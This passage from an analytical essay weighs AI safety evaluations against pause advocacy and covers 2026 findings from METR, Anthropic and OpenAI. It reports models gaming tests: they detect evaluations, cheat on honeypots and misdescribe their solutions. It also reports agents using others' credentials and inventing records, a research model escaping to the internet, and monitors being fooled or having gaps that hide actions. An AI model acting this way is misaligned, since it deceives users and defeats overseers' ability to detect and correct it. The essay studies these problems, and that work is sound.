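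Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how uncertainty can make a warning less clear. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company set the threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build ever more capable successors.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August, it said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold.

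METR spent 11 weeks inside the company checking that claim. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but the range around its estimate of a twofold increase extends well above and below the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

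METR disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it, so better access alone wouldn't have settled the question. An evaluation can therefore detect a dangerous trend but be too imprecise to show when a company has crossed its own threshold.

### Models that recognise a test

A test may also fail because the model detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This mainly affects tests of what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do.

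The problem seems to be growing. METR's *Notes* describes a November study in which AI agents investigated 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task resembled a honeypot (a deliberate temptation to misbehave).

Anthropic has measured its models' awareness of being tested both inside the models and in what they write. An investigator uses tools that reveal some of a model's internal workings, and a judge scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears to have shaped a real choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

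Those percentages don't show whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of either. Without an estimate, an outsider can't correct the model's safety scores for the effect.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a honeypot task, sometimes adding a sentence to tell them it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. This cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

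Fable 5.2 had cheated in about 10% of runs on a wider set of honeypots, a third of the rate for Opus 5.5, but peralice found that it had misdescribed some of its solutions. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws. The experiment took a couple of days and used the wording that had seemed most likely to reveal a change, and peralice describes it as tentative. Even so, it is a good reason not to accept a low honeypot score as proof of honesty.

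METR had anticipated this in June. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because the misbehaviour suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR wrote that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection rather than become better aligned. It thought testing before release could never show which had happened, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

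Some evaluation errors make models look less safe than they are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use. The tests could therefore be used to choose the safer of two models, but they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour, so they wouldn't show whether either was safe enough to release.

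OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal work, and uses other AI agents to search for conditions in which the models misbehave. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. But a METR researcher, working inside Anthropic for the Frontier Risk Report and playing a misaligned AI, disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the planning notes, so doing the same would be much harder for an AI that has to plan in readable text.

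### Who acted in 2026

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests is the best example of all three links working. OpenAI has since published system cards, its reports on a model's safety tests, for GPT-6.2, so the decision delayed the company's next model but did not stop development of more capable ones.

OpenAI paused training after real incidents, first the attack on Hugging Face and then a September escape in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October. By then OpenAI had blocked internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. This uncovered previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed.

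The pauses show that a company will stop valuable work when the danger is undeniable. But the warning came from actual harm or a near miss. Relying on such warnings works only if the first serious failure is small enough to recover from, and people who expect a sudden catastrophe doubt that it will be.

Outside evaluators have also prompted repairs. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A patch costs a company much less than a halt, so its willingness to patch is only weak evidence that it would stop for years.

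Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is understandable, since a careful company that stops alone may lose the lead to a careless one. But the change makes a pause least likely in a close race, when companies also have the least time for testing.

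Evaluators can't force a company to act, and they sometimes need its permission to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. OpenAI had a similar right over the parts of METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on nonpublic information. METR said it had made no changes it considered problematic, but warned that the work "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight". A company that allows criticism in a routine review might be less willing to allow a finding that threatened its main product.

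On this evidence, a 0.5 chance that someone acts is plausible if action means a patch or a delay of a few weeks, but much too high if it means a halt lasting years, which no developer has yet accepted because of a test. If the chance of a lasting halt is 0.1, evaluation's toy result when there is little warning falls from 6% to 1.2% (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.012). That is about the same as advocacy's result, but evaluation costs 6.6 times as much.

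### Where each side depends on the other

The two kinds of spending are less independent than they appear in the scenario table, because evaluators produce much of the evidence that a treaty campaign needs. METR's report on Anthropic persuaded many people that dangerous AI could arrive sooner than they had thought, according to thezvi, who responded that society could still stop the companies. METR's work gave supporters of a halt a stronger argument, although METR has not asked for one.

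How a funder divides its budget between evaluation and advocacy may not show how hard it thinks alignment is. Suppose the chance of a halt to AI development depends on the evidence multiplied by the political pressure, and each grows with the square root of its budget. An equal split is then best, even for a funder who is certain that alignment is hard and that only a halt can help. If good evidence costs more to produce than pressure, or responds better to extra money, the same funder might reasonably spend more on evaluation.

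Verifying a treaty would depend less on evaluators. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement relies mainly on tracking chips and inspecting the buildings that hold them, which takes different skills from testing a model. But the Future of Life Institute's statement would keep its prohibition at least until scientists reached a consensus on safety, and they could hardly reach one without tests they trusted. If models can reliably fool their testers, scientists will never reach that consensus, and the prohibition will in practice be permanent.

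Evaluations can also make a halt harder. A minister who hears that a model passed its safety tests can use that result to refuse a pause, even if the evaluators attached many warnings. This danger is greatest when alignment is hard and models conceal their behaviour. Supporters of a ban who fund evaluation therefore have good reason to prefer work that looks for clear proof of danger, such as a successful escape, over work that certifies models as safe.

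Pause campaigns often depend on the warning signs they say governments shouldn't wait for. PauseAI's plan relies on turning a crisis into political action, and its sign-ups rose sharply only after the attack on Hugging Face. If a catastrophe comes without an earlier crisis, a movement that relies on one will be of little use. Part of the 13% that goes to advocacy therefore also depends on a warning coming in time.

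ControlAI's work in Britain is the best test of whether persuasion can succeed earlier. In the statement they signed before the Hugging Face attack, legislators asked only for binding regulation. Sobel's bill to prohibit superintelligence came afterwards. The timing doesn't prove that the attack prompted the bill, since Sobel had already proposed emergency shutdown powers in March.
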